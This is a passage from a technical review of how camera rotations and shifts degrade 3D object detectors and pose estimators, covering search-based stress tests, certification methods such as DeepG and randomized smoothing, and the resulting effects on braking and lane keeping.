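| Maximum change, other direction | 21.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Random search | 19.6 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 15.6 | 7.6 | 29–55 |
| DIRECT | 13.8 | 9.4 | 8–10 |
| SimpleDIRECT, three boxes | 14.4 | 7.2 | 8–10 |

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far and tests the point where the model predicts the greatest improvement. It spent most of its running time fitting that model. All three guided methods clearly beat random search, but the table has too little data to rank them. For example, DIRECT and SimpleDIRECT differ by 0.6 objects per frame on the first detector, which is three objects over the five frames.

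The study also used a basic form of Bayesian optimisation, which may not be the strongest competitor in 24 dimensions. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that small changes to basic versions now give some of the best results on problems with many parameters. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used simple linear models, which need little computation, to match the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 parameters.

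Each row for the maximum change comes from a single query, yet on the ResNet-50 version, one such change did as much damage as the best of up to 2,000 random tries. A random point in 24 dimensions almost never has all its parameters near their limits at once. Much of the harm therefore seems to lie towards the edge of the range, where DIRECT is slow.

With a budget of this size, DIRECT can explore little of a 24-dimensional space. Splitting the first box takes 48 queries, two for each parameter. The best new box has 23 long sides left, so splitting it takes 46 queries, the next takes 44, and so on. A search that always split the best new box would need 600 queries before it tested a point where all 24 parameters had changed, and each would have changed only once, to two thirds of its limit. For a horizontal shift in nuScenes, that is about 107 pixels. The search therefore compares large displacements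 with one another and hardly tests the one-pixel effects that aliasing causes.

### Scores under scaling and shift

For the main benchmark, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran SimpleDIRECT with up to 2,500 queries on ten detectors, again with changes of up to 10% of the image size. They did not test rotation. Because their computing power was limited, they used only the validation part of nuScenes mini, a small subset of the dataset. The table gives the scores of the single-frame versions on a scale from 0 to 100.

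| Detector | mAP, unchanged | mAP, after search | NDS, unchanged | NDS, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 18.9 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 20.6 |
| BEVFormer, base | 31.9 | 13.1 | 35.7 | 22.4 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | 29.8 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 19.4 |
| PETR, VoVNet, smaller input | 34.1 | 6.9 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| PETR, VoVNet, larger input | 38.0 | 10.5 | 40.2 | 19.7 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 36.7 | 14.9 | 40.8 | 26.1 |
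| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 42.9 | 11.9 | 47.1 | 27.3 |
| DETR3D | 31.3 | 12.9 | 37.5 | 24.2 |
| ORA3D | 35.9 | 12.7 | 41.0 | 24.9 |
| BEVDet | 30.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 0.0 |

Every detector lost more than half of its mAP. The study names PolarFormer, which represents positions by angle and distance instead of on a square grid, as the most robust. This is true by NDS, but by mAP its VoVNet version scored lower after the search than DETR3D and the base version of BEVFormer. Detectors that scored higher on unchanged images did not reliably score higher after the search.

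BEVDet's score of zero is surprising because the detector had coped well with random image damage in earlier studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the augmentation used in its training is the cause. BEVDet also scored exactly zero when the search changed only colours or added motion blur, so it would be worth checking the test set-up for faults.

Geometry explains part of these losses. If the calibration is left unchanged, the largest permitted shift (about eight degrees of yaw) moves even a perfect detector's boxes about four metres off at a distance of 29 metres, which fails the loosest nuScenes threshold. A search for the highest L will favour such displacements. Scaling and shifting an image are exactly equivalent to changing the camera's focal length and image centre, so repeating the search with matching intrinsic parameters would show how much of the loss comes from the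 network.

On the full validation set, the researchers also ran a test that needed less computation. They searched for the worst perturbation on the first and 21st frames of each scene and applied each result to the frames that followed. This resembles a camera that has slipped and stayed out of place more closely than a new perturbation for every frame does. PolarFormer with VoVNet fell from 50.0 to 1.4 mAP. It still scored 42.9 with the worst of five random perturbations per frame, though five is a small sample in 24 dimensions.

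That result is hard to reconcile with the main benchmark. Reusing one frame's perturbation on the next nineteen should do less harm than finding a new one for each frame, yet the same detector scored 11.9 mAP in the benchmark and only 1.4 here. The scenes differ, but the exact scores deserve some caution until someone reproduces them.

Using earlier frames seemed to help. On the full set, the small BEVFormer that uses them fell from 37.0 to 18.1 mAP, while the single-frame version fell from 13.2 to 0.6. But at least in the main benchmark, the researchers ran the search against the single-frame version and reused the resulting images for the other, so the multi-frame version may look more robust partly because the search didn't target it.

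### An aviation example: landing by camera

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested how rotation affects a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. The detector YOLOv8-Pose marks the runway's four corners, and the system keeps the candidate detection with the highest confidence. A geometric solver then calculates the camera position from which the known corners would appear at those pixels.

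When an aircraft rolls, its position stays the same, so a flawless system would return the same position at every roll angle. Any added error therefore comes from the system rather than the geometry, unlike in the BEV benchmark. Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images by up to 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 degrees either way and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. Only the 2-degree range resembles the rotation of a camera that has come loose on a car. The 1,000-metre threshold is also very coarse by road standards, though the median error on unrotated images was already about 200 metres.

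They compared GeoRobust with random sampling and with APGD, a standard gradient attack. APGD needs a gradient, so they replaced the solver with a differentiable one of similar typical accuracy. APGD still did no better than random sampling when only the roll angle varied, and did worse when they also varied image contrast. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles. With rolls of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, it pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, whereas APGD levelled off at around 500 metres.

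The system was most sensitive close to the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, GeoRobust could make more than 90% of images fail with rolls of around 15 degrees, compared with around 30 degrees further out. Theau and Ducoffe filled the empty corners of rotated images with mirrored content. In images taken close to the runway, those corners may contain mirrored pieces of it, which could account for some of the difference.

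### What a search can guarantee

According to Theau and Ducoffe, GeoRobust discarded over 80% of the search range within ten iterations in a test with rolls of up to 15 degrees. They add up the widths of the currently selected boxes and treat the rest of the range as safe. But DIRECT keeps the unselected boxes and comes back to them. In the worked example, the remaining range by this measure would rise from 33% in round 2 to 44% in round 3, because the box around −0.9° returned to the selection.

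An unselected box can contain the worst case. When Jones and Martins ran DIRECT on a test function with many valleys, without the rule against tiny improvements, it spent 255 of its first 415 evaluations around the wrong valley. A box with one of the true minima went unselected all that time because the value at its centre happened to be poor. The 80% figure therefore measures where the search is concentrating.

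The mathematical guarantee is about the long run. As the boxes shrink, DIRECT eventually tests a point arbitrarily close to every point in the range. For a finite search, Wang, Xu and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the gap between the lowest value found and the true minimum is less than

K (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where K is the Lipschitz constant over the rescaled range. With four parameters and 150 rounds, as in the ResNet-50 test, the gap can still be 29% of K. With 24 parameters, halving the bound takes almost 17 million rounds. And because K is unknown, nobody can turn these percentages into an actual margin.

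The bound also requires a function without jumps, but a detector produces them. Theau and Ducoffe list the conditions under which their error is Lipschitz continuous. The same candidate must have the highest confidence throughout the range, the corner positions must change at a limited rate, and the solver must avoid configurations that make it unstable. They give coplanar points as an example, and the corners of a runway are very nearly coplanar. They also set the error to 5,000 metres when the detector misses the runway, which creates another jump.

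They exclude translations because a shift can change which candidate ranks highest, but rotation can do this too. One degree of roll moves a runway corner that is 500 pixels from the image centre by almost nine pixels, enough to cross several steps of a network's sampling grid. Restricting a test to rotation therefore does not guarantee the first condition. A road scene with dozens of objects also has many more boxes that can appear, vanish or swap places.

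The search can still find failures despite jumps. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that DIRECT finds the minimum even of functions that are not smooth, because its test points eventually fill the whole range. Given enough evaluations, DIRECT will therefore test an angle inside any interval where a detector fails. But to be certain of hitting an interval 0.01 degrees wide in a range of 15 degrees either way, it must divide the whole range into thirds eight times. That takes 6,561 evaluations, which amounts to searching a fine grid.

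Choosing the test points more cleverly does not remove this difficulty. Jones and Martins give the argument for any deterministic algorithm that relies only on the function being continuous. Suppose the function is changed so that it dips sharply inside an interval the algorithm leaves untested, and stays the same elsewhere. The algorithm gets the same results, so it tests the same points and misses the dip.

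Anyone can confirm an error that a search finds by rerunning the detector on that image, but a search that finds nothing does not rule out errors at untested points. In the landing study, APGD reached the limit of 45 degrees of roll without causing a failure at most distances from the runway, whereas GeoRobust caused failures at those distances at around 30 degrees or less. The study still describes images on which no attack had succeeded by 45 degrees as lying in a "guaranteed robustness zone". Ruling out errors between tested points requires a proven limit on how fast the image or the output can change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) and *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) take this approach.

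## Proving that no rotation or shift in a range causes an error

However many angles a search tests, an error can lie between two of them. A certificate is a proof, sometimes with a stated probability of error, that no perturbation in a given range changes a network's output. For a classifier f, an image x and a range of angles from θ₁ to θ₂, it states that

f(R_θ(x)) = f(x) for every θ between θ₁ and θ₂,

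where R_θ rotates the image by θ.

Papers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a proof can fail even when no harmful angle exists. The accuracy that remains after a search for harmful angles is an upper bound, because the search can miss some.

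### Why bounds for pixel norms become too loose

Many certificates cover norm-bounded attacks, and interval bound propagation is a simple way to obtain one. The software gives every pixel a lowest and a highest value, then calculates lower and upper bounds on each layer's outputs in turn. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the network classifies every image within the pixel limits correctly.

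In principle this also works for rotations and shifts, once the software has found the range of each pixel over all permitted movements. But intervals treat pixels as independent. If the earlier row 0, 0, 200, 0, 0 shifts right by s pixels, with s between 0 and 1, bilinear interpolation gives the third pixel the value 200(1 − s) and the fourth the value 200s, so their sum is always 200. As intervals, both pixels range from 0 to 200 and their sum from 0 to 400. The proof then also has to cover rows in which the bright point is missing or appears twice, which no shift can produce.

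A norm bound is even looser because it lets every pixel change by up to the same amount. If a one-pixel shift turns even one white pixel black, that amount has to cover the whole brightness range, so the set contains every possible image.

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report that interval bounds certified 20.2% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way and none for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

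Splitting the range into small pieces tightens the bounds. For s between 0.50 and 0.51, one pixel lies between 98 and 100 and the other between 100 and 102, so their sum lies between 198 and 202. But each piece needs its own proof.

### Testing every distinct image

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that rotates an image by moving each pixel and rounding its new position to the nearest whole pixel. A tiny change in angle usually leaves all the rounded positions unchanged, so a range of angles yields only a finite number of distinct images. VeriVis runs the network on every one of them instead of using bounds.

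To find these images, VeriVis computes the critical angles at which a pixel's rounded position changes. For example, a rotation of 30 degrees moves the pixel at (1, 0), one step to the right of the centre, to (0.87, 0.5), where its rounded position changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The tool collects these angles for all pixels and sorts them. The image stays the same between two neighbouring critical angles, so one test covers every angle between them.

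For rotations of up to two degrees either way, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has at most 8,370 critical angles, one of 224 by 224 has at most 95,496, and one of 299 by 299 has at most 225,552. The number grows roughly with the cube of the width, because a larger image has more pixels and its outer pixels move further. A nuScenes frame has 29 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image, so by the same scaling it would have more than ten million critical angles.

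Two degrees is a plausible tilt for a camera mount, which is unusual in this literature. Pei and colleagues tested some networks that steer a car from its front camera, and counted an angle as a violation if it changed the predicted steering value by more than 0.1. Over ten images, a network called Rambo averaged about 7,800 violations per image among at most 106,722 angles. Three networks based on Nvidia's Dave design averaged between 370 and 1,720 among at most 8,370. Checking one image took 242 seconds for Rambo and 715 seconds for the classifier VGG-19 on a laptop with a graphics processor.

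VeriVis needs no access to the network's parameters, and it provides an image that reproduces each violation it finds. Its headline success rate, 31.7% of images verified, is the average for one classifier over three smoothing-type filters and mirror reflection, so it does not apply to rotation.

The rounding is a more serious limitation because it moves the image by a whole pixel or not at all, so it cannot represent a half-pixel shift. With bilinear interpolation, almost any additional rotation changes some pixel values slightly, and the number of distinct images becomes too large to enumerate. Many driving networks receive images that software has resized with bilinear interpolation, so a VeriVis certificate covers somewhat different images from the ones they process.

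### Straight-line bounds on every pixel

In the example of the bright point, both pixel values are straight-line functions of s. A proof that keeps them in that form can add 200(1 − s) and 200s and get exactly 200. DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to rotation, where a pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. It encloses each curve between two straight lines. Cohen and colleagues explain how it finds the lower line for one pixel over an interval of angles:

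1. It rotates the image to a number of sample angles and finds the line Aθ + B that lies on or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
2. It calculates a limit L on how fast the gap between the pixel's true value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the interval into small parts, measures the gap at the middle of each, and lowers the line far enough to allow for the steepest possible dip between these points.

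If the interval is w degrees wide and has N equal parts, the angle is never more than w/(2N) from a tested midpoint. The corrected line is Aθ + B + δ, with

δ = minᵢ r(θᵢ) − Lw / (2N),

where r(θᵢ) is the gap at midpoint i. Suppose the interval is one degree wide, the smallest gap is zero and the gap changes by at most 50 brightness levels per degree. With 250 parts, the line has to drop by only 0.1 levels. The upper line follows in the same way.

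GeoRobust could only estimate its limit on how fast the whole network's output can change. DeepG needs a limit only for the pixel values of the rotated image, and this can be calculated. How fast a point moves during the rotation depends on its distance from the centre, and the difference between neighbouring pixels limits how fast the brightness changes as it moves.

The lines then pass through the network. A weighted sum of straight lines is a straight line, so convolutions add no error. ReLU adds error because its graph has a corner. If a value can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the software has to bound ReLU from above with the line that rises from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. At an input of zero, this line gives 0.75, although the true output is 0. These errors build up over the layers. They shrink when the interval is narrow, because most values then stay on one side of zero, where ReLU is a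 straight line.

The number of images that can be certified therefore depends heavily on the width of the intervals. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of images with six-degree intervals and 98% with one-degree intervals. They also replaced DeepG's slow optimisation steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once, and called the result Super-DeepG. The table compares the two methods on 100 images per row.

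| Images and movement | Accuracy, unmoved (%) | Certified (%) | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98 | 98 | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99 | 98 | 461 | 1.34 |

Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The last row covers shifts by every fraction of a pixel as well as by whole pixels, which enumeration cannot do. However, a handwritten digit on a black background is very different from a road scene.

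Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for rotations of up to five degrees. This took 3.73 seconds per image, and the network had no special training for rotation. A faster tool, FGV, bounds each step of the rotation formula separately. The resulting bounds are loose, so FGV compensates with extremely narrow intervals. On the same task, it ran out of memory when the intervals became narrow enough to be useful. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to suit FGV, it needed intervals of 0.0002 degrees. A range of 20 degrees therefore takes 100,000 intervals, about the same as the number of critical angles in VeriVis.

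*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel's curve more tightly with several connected line segments instead of one line. With six-degree intervals on MNIST, this method certified 91% of images at 28.3 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 86% at 1.14 seconds. Super-DeepG did better when its computing time was used on narrower intervals.

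### Smoothing over the angle

Proofs that follow bounds through every layer become harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works with networks of any size. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many randomly disturbed copies of the image and returns the most frequent answer. In the original version, the disturbance is random noise on the pixel values. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, use random rotations or shifts instead:

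g(x) = the class c for which P(f(R_β(x)) = c) is largest.

The angle β comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every rotation up to

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal distribution has the share p of its values.

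With σ = 10 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the formula gives 12.8 degrees. For these probabilities, the vote fails at the smallest rotation when f is right at all angles up to 12.8 degrees and wrong at all larger ones. Random rotations of the upright image then exceed 12.8 degrees 10% of the time, so the correct class wins with 90% of the vote. If the image has already turned by 12.8 degrees, half of the random rotations take it past the limit, and the vote is tied.

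Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the software estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

### Why two half-turns do not make a whole one

The argument assumes that rotating an image by γ and then by β gives the same picture as rotating it once by γ + β. Interpolation breaks this assumption. Shifting the row 0, 0, 200, 0, 0 by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 100, 100, 0, and shifting it by another half pixel gives 0, 0, 50, 100, 50, whereas a single shift of one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 200, 0. Likewise, rotating an image twice by 15 degrees in software gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

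Fischer and colleagues handle the difference with a second layer of smoothing. Inside g, they use ordinary pixel noise to make the classifier robust to any pixel change with an ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) of up to E. If interpolation errors stay below E, the inner classifier gives the same answer for both versions of the picture, and the formula for r applies again.

Fischer and colleagues chose the error limit E by measuring the error on sample images at random angles, bounding it over the permitted rotations with interval arithmetic, and checking on further samples how often the bound held. They used E = 0.45 for MNIST and 0.55 for CIFAR-10, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and each limit held for about 99% of images. In the bright-point example, a single point already produces an error of 0.48. To keep whole images within the limit, they blurred each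 image slightly and masked its outer parts before classification.

A car receives only the rotated image, never the upright original. With noise, this makes no difference, because if the answer is stable within a distance r of the noisy image and the original lies within that distance, both get the same answer. But turning a rotated image back does not recover the original, so a proof about the rotated image may not cover the upright one. Fischer and colleagues offer a method that uses intervals to represent all the originals that could have produced the received image, and bounds the error for that whole set. Another version needs less computation but assumes that the error limit found on training images still holds. With that version, they certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits were classified correctly and the same as their unseen originals.

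The two layers multiply the number of network runs. For one MNIST digit, 200 random rotations with 10,000 noisy copies each required two million runs, which took about 22 seconds. A CIFAR-10 image took 90 seconds with fewer rotations. Even without the inner layer, which a valid certificate requires, a smoothed ImageNet classifier needed 5.4 seconds per image for 1,000 rotations. The certificate applies to g, not to the fast network f, so a car would have to run g while driving. At 100 km/h, it would cover about 150 metres in those 5.4 seconds.

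### Covering the range with sampled angles

Li and colleagues rotate the image to N fixed angles across the range, instead of composing rotations, and add pixel noise at each angle. Ordinary smoothing then gives a distance R within which pixel changes cannot alter the answer at any of these angles. If every rotated image in the range lies closer than R to one of the N tested images, the certificate covers the whole range.

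What remains is to bound the largest distance, M, between any rotated image and its nearest tested neighbour. Between each pair of neighbouring tested angles, the method compares images at n finer angles and adds an allowance for what might happen in between. For a range from a to b, this allowance on the squared distance is

L(b − a) / ((N − 1)(n − 1)),

where L limits how fast the squared distance can change. The finer angles are cheap because they involve only comparisons of images. With N = 556 and n = 200, calculating M for a CIFAR-10 image took less than two seconds. The expensive noisy runs, up to 10,000 per angle, happen only at the N coarse angles, and the software stops early where the result is already clear.

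Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image to prevent sudden jumps at the border. This is reasonable for a square photograph with its subject in the middle, but in a 1600 by 900 driving frame, the circle would keep only 44% of the picture and lose both sides of the road.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, take a more general route. They train a second network to imitate the transformation in the form

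T(θ, x) ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the angle, F₂ encodes the image and H turns their sum back into a picture. Extra noise inside this network accounts for the part of the transformation that does not compose exactly. If the imitation is off by at most ε, the certified range shrinks from R to no less than R(1 − Aε), where A is a constant that does not depend on the classifier. The method can handle effects without a simple formula, such as the blur from a rotating camera, for which it certified 39.7% of CIFAR-10 images. But the proof needs ε to hold over all the inputs it covers, and errors measured on examples do not by themselves establish that.

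The table gives certified accuracy in percent for rotations in either direction. The results are from 2019 to 2022 and come from the comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues. The networks and their training differ between rows.

| Method | MNIST, 50° | CIFAR-10, 10° | CIFAR-10, 30° | ImageNet, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | – | 62.5 | 10.6 | – |
| Fischer and colleagues | 82 | 37 | 22 | 16 (random angles only) |
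| TSS | 97.4 | 70.6 | 63.6 | 30.4 |
| GSmooth | 95.7 | 65.6 | – | – |

TSS was the first method to give a full certificate for rotation on ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues' ImageNet result holds only against randomly chosen angles, because bounding the interpolation error for every angle took too much computation.

A certified network is not necessarily more robust than an ordinary one. On ImageNet, the TSS network's accuracy was 37.8% under attacks with rotations of up to 30 degrees, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 30.4% and 37.8%. An ordinary network kept 37.0% under the strongest attack tried. With changes of scale of up to 30%, the ordinary network was clearly more accurate under attack, at 49.8% against 36.4%. Training the smoothed networks on noisy images lowers their accuracy, and on ImageNet their main advantage for these two changes was the proof itself. On CIFAR-10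 with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the TSS network was much more robust, with 69.4% accuracy under attack against 21.4% for the ordinary network.

Whole-pixel shifts compose exactly if the border treatment allows it, so smoothing applies to them without interpolation error. Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet images with TSS for shifts of up to 100 pixels. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) reports 49% for its own method and 28% for TSS, for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction. TSS scored lower on the smaller range, so the two tests must also differ in training or noise settings. TSS rounds shifts to whole pixels and fills the gap at the edge with mirrored content, so its certificate doesn't cover half-pixel shifts or the new scenery that enters the frame when a camera turns.

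### Cameras that turn and move

All the rotations so far correspond to camera roll. Durand and colleagues extended the straight-line bounds to yaw, pitch and changes of camera position. If the camera yaws by ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance u from the image centre takes its content from the distance

u₀ = f tan(arctan(u/f) + ψ)

in the original image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The vertical position changes too, by a factor that depends on u and ψ. The formulas do not contain the distance to the object, so for pure rotation they hold for any scene, apart from content that enters at the edge.

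For changes of position, Durand and colleagues restricted the proof to flat objects, such as traffic signs and road markings. A single matrix, called a homography, describes how an entire flat surface moves in the image. They calculated bounds for six kinds of camera movement and passed these bounds to a verifier for small networks. The table shows the percentage of images they could certify, out of 100 per dataset.

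| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Change of position, up to 1 m (three directions) | 50–73 | 21–83 | 0 |

The zeros for traffic signs are weak evidence of individual errors. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of these cases, and each check took about an hour and a half on average on a laptop. The bounds also contain some images that no camera movement can produce, and a proof fails if the network misclassifies even one of them. Durand and colleagues attribute the result to the networks, which had also done badly against simple norm-bounded attacks in earlier competitions. Filling the image edges more realistically did not change the result.

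Smaller movements are easier to certify. On MNIST, the share of images certified rose from 25% for yaw of up to five degrees to 76% for yaw of up to one degree. But for a network that detects whether a runway is visible and was not trained for robustness, Durand and colleagues certified only 1% of images for one-degree rotations and 16% for movements of ten centimetres.

For scenes that are not flat, the proof requires the distance to every visible point. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues extended smoothing to camera movement in 2022 and later developed a version called pixel-wise smoothing, which requires a point cloud of the scene. Software can use the cloud to calculate what the camera would record from any nearby position. It projects every 3D point into the new image and, where several points fall on one pixel, keeps the nearest to account for objects that hide one another.

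The MetaRoom dataset contains scanned indoor scenes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark based on it, in which verifiers try to certify small networks on images of 32 by 56 pixels, for ranges such as 0.00025 degrees of rotation or a hundredth of a millimetre of movement. Even at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that rotation would shift the image by less than a hundredth of a pixel. These ranges suit tools that propagate bounds through the network, and they do not show how large a range smoothing can certify.

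A road scene is harder to scan than a room because cars and pedestrians keep moving. Recorded lidar data could supply the points for certificates calculated afterwards, but lidar leaves gaps between points and cannot record surfaces that were hidden at the time. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scan with a 3D model that a neural network learns from photographs of an object. Its method, ViewRS, smooths over the camera's three angles and three directions of movement. The resulting certificate covers rendered images, so it applies to real ones only to the extent that the 3D model is accurate.

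### Detectors, control and lidar

Most of these certificates are for classifiers. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues, who want to certify a runway detector, named object detection as their next step. A detector's correct output moves with the image, so the proof has to compare each predicted box with a target that depends on the angle. It could require, for example, that some box of the right class overlaps the moved object by at least 50% at every angle in the range. The bounds would also have to be carried through non-maximum suppression, which keeps or deletes whole boxes.

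Input size is another obstacle, since six nuScenes images have 172 times as many pixels as one 224 by 224 ImageNet image. Smoothing works on large networks, but voting over boxes is harder than voting over labels because the number of boxes can differ between copies of the input.

A network that outputs a steering value is simpler to certify, because the proof only has to show that one number stays within a tolerance. Pei and colleagues checked this by enumeration in 2017. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extended guarantees about camera shifts to networks that turn camera images into a robot's actions. It builds on set-based training, which passes a whole set of inputs through the network and penalises the network when the set of possible outputs is large. This makes the network more robust and easier to verify.

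Rotating a lidar point cloud requires no interpolation. It multiplies the coordinates of each point by a matrix, and two rotations about the same axis add up exactly, apart from computer rounding, so the smoothing formula applies directly. If a point-cloud classifier gives the right answer for at least 90% of random rotations with a standard deviation of one degree, its smoothed version gives the same answer for every rotation of up to 1.28 degrees. This guarantee applies to errors in the stored lidar angle, which rotate all the recorded points together. It does not apply when the sensor itself turns, because the beams then hit different places and the sensor records new points.

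### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate holds for only one image, which Pei and colleagues call local safety. Global safety would cover every possible input and is far harder to prove. Certifying 65% of a test set gives a reasonable estimate of the share of similar images that could be certified, but it does not prove that the next frame a car records is safe, especially if the scene is unlike any in the test set.

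The proof also covers only the changes it describes. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. The figure fell to 61.4% when they also allowed brightness changes of up to 20%, and to 55.2% when they added pixel changes of up to 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm. A camera knocked out of place may also have a cracked or dirty lens, which a proof for rotations alone does not cover. Durand and colleagues assume in their homographies that nothing comes between the camera and the sign as the viewpoint changes, so their proof does not cover a lorry passing in front of the sign.

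Li and colleagues certify images at 99.9% confidence per image. At ten frames per second, a camera records 36,000 frames an hour, so on average up to 36 of them could receive a false certificate. Certifying frames separately also does not guarantee correct object tracks or speed estimates, which depend on the sequence of errors across frames.

In 3D detection, even a perfect certificate for the image network does not cover the camera's calibration. If the camera has turned and the stored angle is out of date, the network can still detect a pedestrian with the same confidence, but the system will put the pedestrian in the wrong place.

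## When a perception error becomes a driving error

If a car's software places a pedestrian half a metre from the true position, the car may still brake in time, but only a test in which the system drives can show whether it does. Most robustness experiments are open-loop, meaning they run a network on recorded images, so its mistakes do not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs steer the vehicle and so determine what its cameras record next. The car may then recover from a mistake, because the next image shows that it is off course, or the mistake may grow.

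### Missed frames and braking distance

A car that detects an obstacle early can afford to miss it in a few frames. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculate the distance in metres that a car needs for a comfortable stop as

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. At 48.3 km/h (30 mph), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car travels 13.4 metres before the brakes act and 12.4 metres while braking, or 25.8 metres in total. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25, it needs 50.7 metres.

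At that speed and ten frames per second, the car moves 1.3 metres per frame. If the detector first finds a stop sign at 50 metres on a dry road, the car has 24 metres to spare, or about 18 frames. On the wet road it has nothing to spare, and each further missed frame moves the stopping point 1.3 metres closer to the junction or past it.

Once the system has found an object, the tracker fills short gaps caused by detector flicker. Flicker is more dangerous if it interrupts braking. Vassilev and colleagues therefore require a detector's confidence to reach 0.75 before the car is within stopping distance and not to fall below that level afterwards.

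They applied this rule to the average confidence of five detectors in 2,028 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with a stopping distance of 25.55 metres. When a parked ambulance partly hid the stop sign in clear weather, the average reached 0.75 only at 13.55 metres. In rain at night, it climbed to 0.68, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then passed the threshold at about 12.5 metres. The scenarios varied weather, light, obstructions and the sign's appearance, but none used a geometric perturbation. The detectors did not control the brakes, so the study measures lost braking distance, not collisions. A small set of recordings from a real vehicle showed similar losses of confidence.

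### Small errors that last

An error too small to matter in one frame can take a car out of its lane if it persists. Suppose a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase turns its front wheels 0.1 degrees too far to the left. If this lasts for one frame at 48 km/h, the car's heading changes by about 0.05 degrees, and 50 metres later the car is 4 centimetres off course. If the error persists, the car follows a slight curve and is 78 centimetres off course after 50 metres and 3.1 metres off after 100, because the deviation grows with the square of the distance.

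This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the steering. Normally the next images show the car drifting and the system steers back, but this works only if the system has the camera's direction right. Many controllers use a method called pure pursuit, which steers towards a point on the planned path a fixed distance ahead. If the camera's stored yaw is wrong, this point appears too far to one side. The car drifts until the point appears straight ahead, then drives parallel to the lane's centre, offset by the distance the error had displaced the point.

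If a car steers towards a point 20 metres ahead with an error of one degree, it settles 35 centimetres off centre. A car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres on each side in a 3.5-metre lane, so it loses about 40% of its space on one side for as long as the error lasts. At 2.5 degrees, it would cross the line. The detection score might barely reflect a 35-centimetre error, since a box displaced by that much still falls within the strictest nuScenes threshold.

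With end-to-end models, small deviations also take the car into situations that differ from the training data, where the model makes larger errors, according to *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025).

### High detection scores before a crash

The detection score can also be high just before a collision. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such cases in the CARLA simulator. They altered the list of detected cars rather than the images, deleting some detections and moving or turning others. Their tracker kept a car on its list for one second after the car's last detection. Before the search, they tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collisions in any of five driving scenarios.

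The search had three steps:

1. Hide one car for the whole run and check whether the automated vehicle hits it.
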